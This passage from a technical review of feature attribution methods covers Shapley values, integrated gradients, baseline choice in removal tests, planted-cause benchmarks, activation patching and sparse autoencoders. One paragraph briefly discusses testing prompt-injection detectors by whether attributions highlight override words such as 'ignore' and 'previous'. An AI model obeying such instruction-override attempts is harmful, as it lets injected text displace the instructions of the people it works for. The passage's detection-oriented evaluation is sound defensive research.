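The same argument applies to other uses of attributions. Bilodeau and colleagues discuss detecting spurious features, which a model should not rely on, and algorithmic recourse, which means advising people how to change an unfavourable decision. Conditional Shapley values fall outside the theorem because, even when a function uses only one feature, they can give nonzero scores to features correlated with it. They are still no safer for these tasks, because models that respond differently to a change in one feature can receive the same conditional scores.

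The theorem assumes completeness and linearity, and limits what anyone can infer from the resulting scores. Sarpong and Commey misreport it as proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable desiderata, so that choosing a method means choosing which axioms to keep. Completeness and linearity are compatible, since integrated gradients satisfies both. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) does prove that a different set of desiderata conflicts, because no ranking of collinear features can be faithful, stable and complete at once.

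### Experiments and direct querying

The theorem shows that misleading models exist, but not that ordinary training produces them. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore ran experiments on eight datasets and found that SHAP and integrated gradients were often little better than random guessing for inferring how trained models responded to changed features. This matters because nobody had designed those models to mislead. The experiments do not give a general error rate, which would depend on the model, the baseline and the size of the change.

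They propose instead to state the question precisely and then run the model repeatedly on changed inputs. For $f(x) = 4x - 3x^2$, inputs of 0.8, 0.9, 1, 1.1 and 1.2 give outputs of 1.28, 1.17, 1, 0.77 and 0.48. The output falls at each step, which could not be inferred from the score of +1.

Querying the model also needs an assumption, because the model could behave differently between the tested values. If the output never changes by more than $L$ per unit of the feature and the tested values are $s$ apart, any output in between is within $Ls/2$ of the output at the nearest tested value. Without such a limit, no finite number of tests can rule out a narrow spike.

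The number of model runs needed to find a change in output depends on how many features may change together. Suppose the output changes only when one feature lies in an unknown stretch covering a quarter of its range. Three runs are enough, because at least one of the values at one quarter, one half and three quarters of the range must fall in that stretch. If the output changes only when ten features all lie in such stretches, testing every combination of these values takes $3^{10}$ = 59,049 runs. Random sampling would need about 3.1 million runs for a 95% chance of finding the change.

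Calculating Shapley values exactly also takes many runs, 1,024 for ten features and a single baseline. Those runs try only two values of each feature, so they can miss the region completely. For a question about one feature, querying the model directly takes fewer runs and is more informative.

The person asking must also decide which other features will change. Günther and colleagues describe a 32-year-old whose bank refuses a loan and advises raising an account balance from $4,000 to $14,000. Saving the money takes two years, and a query that changes only the balance does not show whether the bank's model would approve the loan when the applicant is 34.

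One proposed remedy is to state the conditions under which the advice holds. In an example using a decision tree trained on German credit data, an applicant is advised to open a savings account and save 100 Deutschmarks. The applicant is also told that the advice holds for any larger amount as long as they do not open a checking account, and that a change of job or in the number of dependants could alter the decision.

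### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

Sensitivity and specificity are minimums over all the models in a class, so one awkward model is enough to make a test fail even if it works for almost every model in use. The theorem therefore does not rule out a reading of the scores that is right 90% of the time in some field. But the evidence for such a success rate would have to come from checking the scores against the responses of real models in that field. Models like Model B are also plausible in practice, because many quantities, such as the dose of a drug, have a best level, and a good model's output should rise and then fall as the quantity increases.

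Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, study classes of models rather than a single counterexample. They call an explanation informative if the models consistent with it are, as a class, less able to fit random labels than the original class (that is, have lower Rademacher complexity). By this definition, marginal Shapley values are not informative about decision trees of unlimited depth. The scores depend only on the average output and on outputs at inputs that share at least one feature value with the explained input. A deep enough tree can give those inputs whatever outputs the scores require and still fit any labels elsewhere.

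The result holds even for additive models if each feature's function is a tree of unlimited depth. A score then accurately describes the feature's contribution at its current value but gives no information about its contribution at neighboring values.

A user who knows the model's output on the input can calculate its average output from the sum of the scores. An exact non-zero marginal score also proves that the model uses the feature somewhere. Günther and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that, without further assurances, users cannot deduce anything tangible from current explanations of this kind. However, a loan applicant cannot learn from these two facts what to change.

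### A contrast with the baseline

Another reply is that attributions were never meant to describe slopes. Sundararajan and colleagues designed integrated gradients to credit features that the gradient at the input misses. They require a non-zero score for a feature whenever the input and the baseline differ only in that feature and have different outputs. On this view, the score of +1 for $4x - 3x^2$ is correct because it measures the change in output between an input of 0 and an input of 1.

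The reply correctly describes what the scores mean, and it shows that the error is in the inference, not the arithmetic. With one feature, the score exactly predicts the effect of an intervention, because setting the feature to its baseline value subtracts the score from the output. With several features, the scores exactly predict only the effect of setting all of them to the baseline at once, which subtracts their sum. A single feature's score averages contrasts across many contexts, most of which differ from the actual input.

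Suppose a model has two independent features that are each 0 or 1 with equal probability. It outputs 3 whenever $x_1 = 1$. When $x_1 = 0$, it outputs 4 if $x_2 = 1$ and 0 otherwise. At the input (1, 1), the marginal Shapley values are 0 for $x_1$ and 0.5 for $x_2$. Yet changing only $x_1$ to 0 raises the output from 3 to 4, and changing only $x_2$ to 0 has no effect.

*SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) proves that such cases exist among classifiers, and that an irrelevant feature can have the largest score. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) attributes the problem to the value function and proposes replacements. In the example, an analyst could let $v(S)$ be 1 if the features in $S$ guarantee the actual output, and 0 otherwise. The scores are then 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$. This definition corrects the scores by building one particular question into $v$,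 and they no longer divide up the model's output.

### Assumptions that restore some inferences

Further knowledge about the model can make a score useful for prediction.

| What the user knows | What the user can infer |
|---|---|
| The model is linear | The score divided by the feature's distance from its baseline value or average is the slope everywhere |
| The output always moves in one direction as the feature rises, and there is a single baseline | A non-zero score gives that direction, once the user knows whether the feature is above or below its baseline value |
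| The model is additive | A plot of the feature's scores against its values shows the model's response, apart from a constant |
| The slope at the input, and a limit on how fast the slope changes | The output after a small change, with a known margin of error |

The last row uses the gradient instead of a complete attribution. If the slope changes by at most $\beta$ per unit of input, then after the input changes by $t$, the output is within $\beta t^2/2$ of the straight-line prediction. For $4x - 3x^2$ at an input of 1, the slope is −2 and $\beta$ is 6. The prediction for an input of 1.1 is therefore 0.8, with an error of at most 0.03, and the true output is 0.77. Without a limit on $\beta$, gradients are as uninformative, in Günther and colleagues' sense, as Shapley values. A function can follow a straight line closely and still have tiny, steep ripples, and the gradient then describes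 only the ripple at the input.

An analyst can also move the baseline closer to the input, which removes one of the theorem's assumptions. *On Locality of Local Explanation Models* (2021) replaces the whole population with a group of similar cases, and *VARSHAP* (2025) proposes another local method because ordinary SHAP depends on distant data. For $4x - 3x^2$ at an input of 1, the score is −0.25 with a baseline of 0.5 and −0.17 with a baseline of 0.9. Dividing each score by the distance from the baseline gives −0.5 and −1.7, which approach the true slope of −2. Scores from a nearby baseline don't explain much about why this case differs from a typical one, so one baseline cannot both approximate the slope and explain that difference.

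These inferences depend on facts that the scores do not contain and that a user has to get from the developer, the known form of the model or further runs.

### Inputs unlike any tested

Predicting a model's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs is harder still. An attribution over ten features gives ten scores, but the value function has 1,023 unknown values even when the output on the full input is known. The scores therefore cannot determine the model's outputs on the mixtures of input and baseline used to compute them, and those mixtures are only a small part of the possible inputs.

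In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) show that a network's behavior on familiar inputs may not reveal how it will treat new ones. They trained 270 small Transformers, the type of network behind language models, to classify strings of parentheses. Every training string either had equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses and was properly nested, or had unequal numbers, so a network could succeed by checking the nesting or merely by counting. On new strings with equal numbers in the wrong order, some networks followed the nesting rule and others the counting rule. A few judged these strings by their first symbol, a rule they did not use on familiar strings.

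Consider explaining a network's output on the familiar string "()()" by deleting symbols. Deleting any one symbol leaves unequal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, so both rules reject the result. Deleting the first and last symbols leaves ")(", on which the rules disagree. Shapley values can therefore differ between networks that follow different rules, but only because the calculation includes the unfamiliar string ")(". The network's answer to that string is more informative than a Shapley value, which averages it with the answers to other strings.

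When no suitable test inputs are available, the remaining evidence is inside the model. Li and colleagues examined how much weight a network's attention gave each symbol in familiar strings, and could usually predict from this that the network would follow the nesting rule. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) uses mechanisms found on familiar inputs to predict whether a language model will answer unfamiliar ones correctly, and tests this on five tasks. According to *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026), detecting failures to generalise is still a significant challenge for interpretability research.

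## Tests against planted causes, and the baselines inside the tests

Attribution methods often disagree about the same output. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of one prediction was below 0.5 (identical rankings would give 1). Researchers can test which ranking is more faithful in two ways. They can remove the features with the highest scores and measure how much the output changes, or plant a cause in a known place and check whether it gets a high score. Removal works with any model and any input, but the tester has to replace the removed features with something, so the test needs its own baseline.

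### Scores based on removal

Researchers commonly use four removal scores. Each starts from a list of the features, ordered from the highest attribution to the lowest.

| Score | Procedure | Result for a faithful ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Replace the features one at a time from the top of the list, and add up the outputs after each step | Low, because the output falls early |
| Insertion | Start with every feature replaced, restore them one at a time from the top, and add up the outputs | High, because the output rises early |
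| Comprehensiveness | Remove only the top few per cent and measure the drop in output | Large drop |
| Sufficiency | Keep only the top few per cent and measure the drop in output | Small drop |

These scores depend only on how an attribution ranks the features, so it can do well even if the values it assigns are the wrong size. They also handle redundant features badly. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, point out that under an OR rule, whichever feature is removed first appears useless in the test.

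The choice of replacement matters even in a linear model. For example, $f = 2x_1 + x_2$ outputs 7 for the input (2, 3).

| Replacement values | Feature removed first | Outputs after one and two removals | Deletion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | $x_1$ | 3, 0 | 3 |
| (0, 0) | $x_2$ | 4, 0 | 4 |
| (1, 0) | $x_1$ | 5, 2 | 7 |
| (1, 0) | $x_2$ | 4, 2 | 6 |

A lower deletion score is better, so $x_1$ should be deleted first when the replacement values are (0, 0), but $x_2$ should be deleted first when they are (1, 0). Integrated gradients and Shapley values both give attributions of (4, 3) with a baseline of (0, 0) and (2, 3) with a baseline of (1, 0). In a linear model, an attribution always gets the best possible deletion score when it uses the same baseline as the test. Someone who compares two methods this way may therefore only learn which one uses the test's baseline.

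### Rankings that change with the baseline

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, measured how much this matters for real image classifiers by testing attribution methods on a ResNet50 with 11 baselines and 14,000 explanations. Some baselines added noise, and some replaced pixels with a single value such as zero or the mean. Others shuffled or averaged neighbouring pixels, or kept only some of the image's spatial frequencies.

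The methods' ranking by deletion score changed greatly with the baseline, so a researcher could make a favoured method look better by choosing a suitable baseline. Deletion rankings were equally unstable for a second type of network, a Vision Transformer, in a test with nine baselines and 6,000 explanations.

Insertion rankings were much more stable for the ResNet50, but this is weak evidence that they are right. Insertion starts with an image made entirely of the baseline, and about 80% of the insertion score came from images far from the training data. A feature ranking scores well if it quickly turns an unnatural image into one the network recognises. Most of the deletion score came from images still close to the training data. Picard and colleagues also tested an earlier proposal to subtract the deletion score from the insertion score, but the resulting rankings still depended on the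 baseline.

A similar result provably holds for linear models. If the test replaces features with zeros, the best ranking comes from multiplying each feature's value by its weight. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros produce this ranking, as does covering one feature at a time. If the test instead adds random noise between 0 and 1 to the removed features, the best ranking depends only on the weights.

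Picard and colleagues conclude that plain gradients, which rank the largest weight first, are best in this second case. Their proof seems to contain a sign error, because positive noise raises the output most for the feature with the largest weight. In the example above, the average outputs are 8 and 8.5 if $x_1$ goes first, but 7.5 and 8.5 if $x_2$ goes first. The smallest weight should therefore come first, and plain gradients give the worst order. Their wider point holds, because the best order still differs between the two baselines.

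### Removing information while staying close to the data

Picard and colleagues want a baseline that removes information without producing off-distribution inputs. They measure how much information is left by the size of the network's raw class scores as the baseline replaces more of the image. They also compare the network's internal representation of the altered image with that of the nearest training image to measure how unusual the image has become.

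None of the existing baselines did well on both measures. Baselines that removed more information also moved the images further from the data. For most baselines, the network confidently predicted some class even when the baseline replaced the whole image, so these images were not neutral inputs to the network.

Filling the gaps with a generative model can restore the removed evidence, as it can in a Shapley calculation. In an example from Picard and colleagues, a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them, and the generator fills the removed background with snow again.

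Their remedy is to search for an image that leaves the network's last layer with nothing to work on. If $h(x)$ is the list of numbers that enters the last layer, the baseline is

$$x' = \arg\min_x \lVert h(x) \rVert^2$$

When these numbers are all zero, the class scores are just the last layer's biases. To keep the image fairly natural, the search fixes the strength of each spatial frequency at its dataset average and adjusts only how the frequencies line up. The tester uses one such image per network for every input. The baseline images for nine networks looked very different from one another.

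This baseline removed more information than the others for a given distance from the data, partly because the search makes $h(x)$ small, which also makes the class scores small. Picard and colleagues do not check its rankings against a case where the right answer is known, so they show that the baseline is better on their two measures, but not that it identifies the most faithful method. They also acknowledge that the search may not find the best solution. Deletion scores from different networks are hard to compare because each network has its own baseline.

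### Removal tests on text

Testers of language models face the same choice. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026), one of several recent works to use removal scores on these models, notes that many implementations replace tokens instead of deleting them, to keep the text the same length.

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, measured how much this decision affects the verdict. They keep the highest-scoring 20% of a text's tokens and either delete the rest or replace them with tokens from other texts. They then calculate how much of the original output remains:

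$$\text{share kept} = \frac{s(\text{altered text}) - s(\text{empty text})}{s(\text{full text}) - s(\text{empty text})}$$

Here $s$ is the model's score for its original answer. In their illustration, a model scores "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" 0.78 for positive sentiment and an empty text 0.50. With only "gorgeous" and "seductive" kept, the score is 0.72 if the other words are deleted and 0.61 if they are replaced. The two words therefore preserve 79% of the signal under deletion and 39% under replacement.

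They also compare each explanation with 50 random selections of the same size and report how often the explanation scores better. This corrects for the damage that any removal does. They tested seven language models on four tasks, with explanations based on attention weights (how strongly a model draws on each token) and on gradients.

For attention, switching from deletion to replacement moved 5 of the 28 combinations of model and task across the 55% win rate that counted as positive evidence. The largest change was for Llama-3.2 on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, where the win rate fell from 86% to 43%. But on short texts, half of the differences between deletion and replacement were below 2 percentage points. On long film reviews, replacement usually gave higher win rates, perhaps because deleting 80% of a long review leaves very little natural text.

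A more serious problem was that in 18 of 56 tests with deletion, the explanation did better than random tokens less than half the time. Most of these tests involved gradient explanations that gave their highest scores to words such as "a" at the start of the sentence.

Without a comparison to random removals, comprehensiveness can make a poor explanation look good. Basu and Chakraborty applied the same method to the steps in larger models' written reasoning. For Llama-70B on one set of questions, removing the top-ranked steps gave a comprehensiveness of 0.95. But those steps beat random ones only 19% of the time, so almost any removal would have damaged the answer.

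Some tests remove tokens at random, keeping each token with a probability equal to its score. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) shows that this favours methods whose scores are high on average. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 keep three of four tokens on average, while scores of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 keep only one, although both lists rank the tokens identically. The first list will usually look better on sufficiency because the model sees more of the text.

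They correct this by raising all of a method's scores to a common power, chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share of words. After the correction, no single method was best on sufficiency across their tests with Llama and Mistral models. Their own gradient-based method did well on comprehensiveness.

### Planting a feature in the training data

One early way to avoid off-distribution inputs was to retrain the model. In ROAR (remove and retrain), which Hooker and colleagues proposed in 2019, the tester removes the top-ranked features from the training data and trains a new network on what is left. A large fall in accuracy suggests that the removed features mattered. Zhou and colleagues point out that the new network may do equally well with features that the original did not use, a difficulty that also arises with the retrained particle-physics networks.

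A tester who plants a cause doesn't have to infer it from a drop in accuracy, but still has to make sure that the model uses it. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) therefore defines the correct answer as the features that influence the model's prediction, whether or not they determine the label in the data.

Yang (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, built an early benchmark of this type from images and models for which the relative importance of features was known. Some methods often gave high scores to features that mattered less. Zhou and colleagues question whether the importance in such benchmarks is known, because a network may use only the object or only the background of a picture when both predict its label.

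They solved this by making the original features useless. They took photographs of similar bird species, reassigned the labels at random, and then altered every image with a positive label. The alteration was a watermark, blur, noise, or a change of brightness or hue. Since the bird no longer predicts the label, a network can beat 50% accuracy on new images only by detecting the alteration.

Of 100 networks, 70 reached at least 95% accuracy. Zhou and colleagues then calculated what share of the total attribution, ignoring signs, fell in the region that the alteration could affect, and they expected nearly 100%. SHAP did best of the five methods, but when the region covered 40% of the image, it averaged only 69%, compared with an expected 40% for a random map. The results varied with the type of alteration, and no method was consistently close to 100%.

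The expectation of 100% is somewhat strict. High accuracy shows that the alteration determines which class scores highest, but the class score can still vary with other pixels, and a correct attribution would reflect this. The methods' failure to track learning is harder to excuse. As a network's accuracy rose during training, its reliance on the alteration must have risen too, yet the region's share rose steadily only for SHAP with watermarks.

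Zhou and colleagues also planted a cause in beer reviews by changing every article to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones. Articles made up 7.9% of the words but received only 8.6% of the attention weight in networks with over 97% accuracy. The words that determined the label therefore got barely more attention per word than the rest.

A missing watermark was harder for the methods to detect than one that was present. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) report a similar gap for features inside the language model GPT-2 Small. They compared pairs of sentences that differed by a planted change in sentiment. When the change added sentiment, the attributions separated the affected features from the others with a score of 0.79, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When it removed sentiment, the score was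 0.52.

The baseline probably explains part of this. Covering a region of an image can hide a watermark but cannot add one, so a method that compares the image with a copy that has a patch blanked out cannot measure the effect of a missing watermark. A baseline image with the watermark would allow that comparison.

Other benchmarks build the model directly instead of training it. *XAI-Units* (2025) runs attribution methods on small hand-made networks with known behaviour, and on trained networks for comparison. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes researchers who compile simple programs into a network's weights. The cause is then certain, but the networks may differ from the ones people need to explain. Zhou and colleagues advise developers to first train a version of their own model that must use a known feature, and to check that the explanation method highlights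 that feature.

### Code words that trigger a decision

Testers can also plant a cause by giving a language model a new rule, which it can follow without retraining. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026), Julien Delaunay studied models that return probabilities for a fixed list of answers in a single step, without writing text. Each test case is a routine medical note that the models would normally give less than a 2% probability of needing immediate care. The question adds a rule, for instance that any note containing the code word "velvet" needs immediate care. The rule stays in place while the explanation method deletes words from the note.

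The code words have no medical meaning, so the models react to them only because of the rules. Delaunay wrote 86 cases with six types of rule, and asked each as both a three-way choice and a yes-or-no question. The table shows what percentage of the code words that activated the rule appeared at the top of each method's ranking. If two words activated the rule, for example, only the top two places count.

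| Rule | Evaluations scored | Removing one word at a time | LIME | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One code word | 22 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| One code word in capitals | 20 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Either of two words (OR) | 28 | 71% | 89% | 100% |
| Any of three words (OR) | 28 | 64% | 57% | 100% |
| Both of two words (AND) | 26 | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| One code word and an inactive decoy | 24 | 96% | 100% | 100% |

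Removing one word at a time does badly on OR rules because the remaining code words keep the rule active. With two code words, the probability stayed between 0.97 and 0.999 after one was removed, so tiny fluctuations decided the ranking. LIME has a similar problem because, if it removes half the words at random, seven out of eight altered notes still contain at least one of three code words.

Shapley values also work for notes with very few words. A code word changes the decision whenever it is added before the other code words, which happens in half of the orders when there are two code words and in a third when there are three. This is enough to distinguish it from ordinary words.

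Each rule has only 28 evaluations, and they are not independent because the same 12 three-word cases appear with several models and both types of question. Even if they were independent, a perfect result would be compatible with a true failure rate of about 10%. A random ranking found none of the code words for the two-word OR rule but 41% for the three-word rule, which also suggests that a few cases have a large influence.

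Delaunay scored only evaluations in which the model followed the rule. This is reasonable, since a code word that the model ignores is not a cause of its output. However, the results do not show whether attributions would reveal that a model did not follow the rule. The smallest model followed it only 34% of the time, and the three others in the table followed it 88% to 94% of the time. Those rates imply about 529 usable evaluations, but the table covers 148, and Delaunay does not explain the difference.

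### Distinguishing OR from AND

Because Shapley values cannot distinguish OR from AND, Delaunay also calculated the Shapley interaction index for pairs of the highest-scoring words. Delaunay counted a rule as recovered if the correct pairs ranked highest and had the correct sign. When the baseline is a note without the code words, the correct sign is negative for OR and positive for AND.

| Rule | Recovered from probabilities | Recovered from log odds |
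|---|---|---|
| Either of two words | 82% | 100% |
| Any of three words | 57% | 89% |
| Both of two words | 100% | 92% |

For the three-word OR rule, the result improved from 16 to 25 of the 28 evaluations. Log odds magnify differences between probabilities close to 1. For example, 0.97 and 0.999 differ by 0.03 as probabilities but by 3.4 in log odds. Log odds also magnify differences near zero, which probably explains why results with log odds were slightly worse on AND rules, where most altered notes have a probability close to zero.

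The OR rule would not show in log odds if each code word added a fixed amount to them, as each clue did in the diagnostic example. But the sign was negative for every correct pair, so the models' log odds must rise less for a second code word than for the first.

A method that tested only pairs within the full note recovered just one of the 28 three-word OR rules on either scale, because the third code word kept the rule active whatever happened to the other two.

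### Less certain causes

Delaunay's results were much weaker when the planted words had an ordinary meaning. In another test, the smallest model judged the urgency of invented patient notes. One or two sentences in each note described symptoms that determined the correct answer. For notes the model classified correctly, the table shows the percentage of top-ranked words that came from those sentences, and comprehensiveness from the removal test. The ranges cover the two types of question.

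| Method | Top words from the symptom sentences | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Removing one word at a time | 55–56% | 0.38–0.43 |
| LIME | 50–52% | 0.46 |
| KernelSHAP | 48–49% | 0.42–0.45 |
| Random ranking | 33–34% | 0.05–0.06 |

The best method differs between the two tests. Removing one word at a time has the highest share of words from the planted sentences but the lowest comprehensiveness of the three methods, probably because the symptoms determine the label in the data, while the model may also respond to other words. For one patient with a seizure, KernelSHAP gave "emergency" a score of 0.22, almost as high as the 0.27 for "seizing", although "emergency" came from an introductory sentence that appears whatever the symptoms. If the model did rely on that word, the planted sentences are the wrong standard for judging the explanation.

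Delaunay also examined attempts to make a language model ignore its instructions, and checked whether the methods ranked words such as "ignore" and "previous" highest. Removing one word at a time found 33% of these words, while KernelSHAP found 9% on the probability scale and 23% in log odds. These are only the words a person would expect the detector to use, so a low percentage could mean that the explanation is wrong or that the detector responds to something else.

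### Words, tokens and masks

Delaunay repeated the removal tests with subword tokens in place of words. For the smallest model, comprehensiveness changed by less than 0.03 for every attribution method. This suggests that words are fine-grained enough to find the influential parts of these texts. The removal test depends only on the ranking, so the result does not show that a word's total score stays the same when the analyst splits it into subwords.

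Replacing words with the symbol [MASK] made a larger difference. In the three-way version of the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, comprehensiveness fell from 0.66 to 0.58 for KernelSHAP and rose from 0.20 to 0.30 for a random ranking, so KernelSHAP's advantage over chance shrank from 0.46 to 0.29.

Delaunay prefers deletion because [MASK] never appeared in the models' training. Deletion does separate the methods from chance more clearly in these tests, but Basu and Chakraborty's results suggest that the best choice varies with the length of the text. They recommend reporting more than one kind of removal.

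### Why code words are an easier case

KernelSHAP's perfect results do not contradict the impossibility theorem, which concerns models that can behave one way near the input and another way near the baseline. A code word is either present or deleted, and the deleted state is the baseline. The Shapley calculation therefore runs the model both with the word and without it, and there are no intermediate states left to test.

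The rules are also simple in that adding a code word can switch the decision on but never off. For any such rule, the exact Shapley value is positive for every word that can affect the decision and zero for every other word. If the model follows the rule exactly, a ranking by Shapley values must therefore put the code words first. The experiment adds evidence that the models kept following the rule in heavily shortened notes, and that a sample of at most 512 coalitions was enough to estimate the scores.

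A less regular rule can still defeat the method. Suppose a note needs immediate care if it contains "velvet", "cobalt" and "zenith", or if it contains exactly one of "cobalt" and "zenith" without "velvet". For a note with all three words, we can work out what "velvet" contributes to each possible coalition.

| Code words already present | Effect of adding "velvet" | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1/3 |
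| "cobalt" | −1 | 1/6 |
| "zenith" | −1 | 1/6 |
| Both | +1 | 1/3 |

The weighted average for "velvet" is 0, the same score an ordinary word gets, although deleting "velvet" from this note would reverse the decision. "Cobalt" and "zenith" score 1/2 each. Sampling more coalitions would not change the score for "velvet", because 0 is its exact Shapley value.

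## Input attributions and the network's internal computation

Like the earlier pair of ReLU networks, two networks can give the same output on every input and still calculate it in different ways. For a simpler pair, suppose the inputs are $a$, $b$ and $c$. An "expanded" network calculates the products $ab$ and $ac$ and adds them. A "factored" network adds $b$ and $c$, then multiplies the sum by $a$:

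$$ab + ac = a(b + c)$$

On the input (2, 3, 4), both networks output 14. With a baseline of zeros, Shapley values and integrated gradients both give attributions of 7 for $a$, 3 for $b$ and 4 for $c$ for either network.

Another baseline would change these scores, but by the same amount for both networks. Shapley values use only the model's outputs and integrated gradients use only its gradients, and both are the same for the two networks. Redefining the features doesn't distinguish the networks either. Scoring $b$ and $c$ as one feature gives 7 to $a$ and 7 to the pair in both networks, even though only the factored network has a step for the sum of $b$ and $c$.

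We can distinguish the two networks by raising $a$ from 2 to 3 while holding every internal step before the last at its current value. The expanded network still outputs 14, because it has already used $a$ to calculate the products 6 and 8. The factored network outputs 21, because it multiplies the stored sum of 7 by the new value of $a$.

Implementation invariance requires that networks with equal outputs get equal scores, so scores that satisfy it can't identify the internal route. Sundararajan and colleagues criticise DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, which pass scores backwards through a network's layers, because they can score equivalent networks differently. But a method that is sensitive to the internals may still not reveal them. For example, dividing the 14 backwards, one step at a time, gives 6 to $ab$ and 8 to $ac$ in the expanded network. Splitting each product equally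 between its factors then gives $a$, $b$ and $c$ scores of 7, 3 and 4 again. In the factored network, $a$ and the sum get 7 each, and the sum's 7 divides into 3 for $b$ and 4 for $c$, so the two networks get the same scores.

### When the input-output function is enough

For many purposes this limit does not matter. Sundararajan and colleagues describe the aim of attribution as understanding a network's input-output behaviour. If two banks' models give the same output for every possible application form, any advice that helps a loan applicant with one will also help with the other, so the input-output function is all the causal structure that matters to the applicant.

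How a network computes its output matters to someone who plans to change the network. Suppose only the multiplications have adjustable weights. Further training could then strengthen $ab$ without strengthening $ac$ in the expanded network, but both terms would grow together in the factored network because it has only one multiplication. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give further training as one reason to want more than a match on observed behaviour. Another is that people see only a small sample of what a system does, and its internals may help predict the rest, as they did for the networks that classified parentheses.

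### Activation patching

In *activation patching*, an analyst replaces one internal value while the network runs on an input and measures the change in output. The replacement is often the value recorded when the network runs on a second input.

The replacement value works like a baseline. Suppose the factored network's data consist of two equally common inputs, (2, 3, 4) and (1, 1, 1), so the internal sum $b + c$ is 7 or 2. The table shows how the output of 14 changes when the analyst replaces the 7.

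| Replacement | Value | New output | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0 | −14 |
| Mean over the data | 4.5 | 9 | −5 |
| Resampled from the other input | 2 | 4 | −10 |
| Optimised constant | 6 | 12 | −2 |

The optimised constant keeps the outputs as close as possible to the originals, here by minimising the average squared error over the two inputs. It is above the mean because an error in the sum adds more to the squared error when $a$ is large. The change caused by substituting this constant measures what the network loses when it can no longer adapt this step to the input. Zeroing the step also removes its usual contribution, which may be large and the same for every input.

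Figures that Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) report in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* show how much the choice of baseline can matter in a language model. They replaced the activations (internal values) at layer 8 of GPT-2 Small with approximate copies, and compared the resulting increase in the model's prediction error with the increase from removing the activations altogether. For their coarsest copies, the increase was 91.5% smaller than the increase from setting the activations to zero, and 87.6% smaller than the increase from setting them to their averages. The copies raised the error by the same amount in both comparisons, so that amount was 8.5% of the increase from zeroing and 12.4% of the increase from averaging. Zeroing must therefore have raised the error by almost 1.5 times as much as averaging did. The figures for seven finer sets of copies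 imply ratios between 1.4 and 1.5. For the larger model Gemma 2 2B, the ratio was only about 1.2.

A resampled value has the advantage that the network produces it for some input. It can still be inconsistent with the rest of the network's state, just as a Shapley calculation can combine a child's age with a driving licence.

### Neurons, heads and directions

Patching also requires choosing a unit. Leask and colleagues write that researchers first hoped to use single neurons and the attention heads, which move information between tokens in a language model. But many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, and one concept may be spread over many neurons.

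Suppose the factored network stores $a$ and the sum $s = b + c$ in two neurons, $h_1 = s + a$ and $h_2 = s - a$, and the next layer recovers $a$ and $s$. The neurons hold 9 and 5 for the input (2, 3, 4), and 3 and 1 for (1, 1, 1).

| Value taken from the second input | Implied $a$ | Implied $s$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 7 | 14 |
| Neuron $h_1$ | −1 | 4 | −4 |
| Neuron $h_2$ | 4 | 5 | 20 |
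| Direction $(h_1 + h_2)/2$ | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Only the last patch changes the sum without changing $a$. Patching either neuron produces a value of $a$ that neither input contains. A *direction*, a weighted combination of neurons, is the better unit here. Geiger and colleagues describe a real case, a small network trained to judge whether two pairs of objects show the same relation (both matching or both different). Researchers could not find groups of neurons that represented the two comparisons, but found suitable directions by rotating the coordinates of a layer.

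### Features from sparse autoencoders

A *sparse autoencoder* searches for useful directions automatically. It is a separate network that rewrites a layer's activations $h$ as a sum of a few components from a large dictionary:

$$h \approx h_0 + \sum_i f_i(h)\, d_i$$

Each $d_i$ is a fixed direction, $h_0$ is a constant, and $f_i(h)$ is the strength of component $i$, which is zero for most inputs. Training rewards an accurate sum and penalises the use of many components at once. Researchers call the components features and often find that each responds to a recognisable topic, such as rugby. The analyst chooses the number of components, which is called the dictionary size.

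Leask and colleagues tested whether the resulting features are a complete list of basic units. They trained eight autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, each with between 768 and 98,304 features, and moved features from larger autoencoders into smaller ones. Of the 1,536 features in one autoencoder, 657 had no close counterpart in the autoencoder with 768. One feature of this kind responded to the phrase "make sure". Adding such features to the smaller autoencoder tended to make it more accurate, so it had missed some information altogether.

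Larger dictionaries are more complete, but they also merge simpler features. For example, if a layer represents three colours and three shapes, a small dictionary can have six features and describe a blue square with two of them, "blue" and "square". A larger one can have nine features, one for each combination, and needs only one to describe the same square. The penalty for using many features per input therefore favours the nine combined features.

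Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second autoencoder on the directions of a dictionary with 49,152 features. It broke a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included science, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. A language model given descriptions of a feature's parts picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts explained only 55% of the variation in the directions, so the decomposition is far from exact. Even so, these results are good evidence that dictionary size determines which features appear. Leask and colleagues advise choosing the size to suit the task, and are unsure whether a single correct set of units exists.

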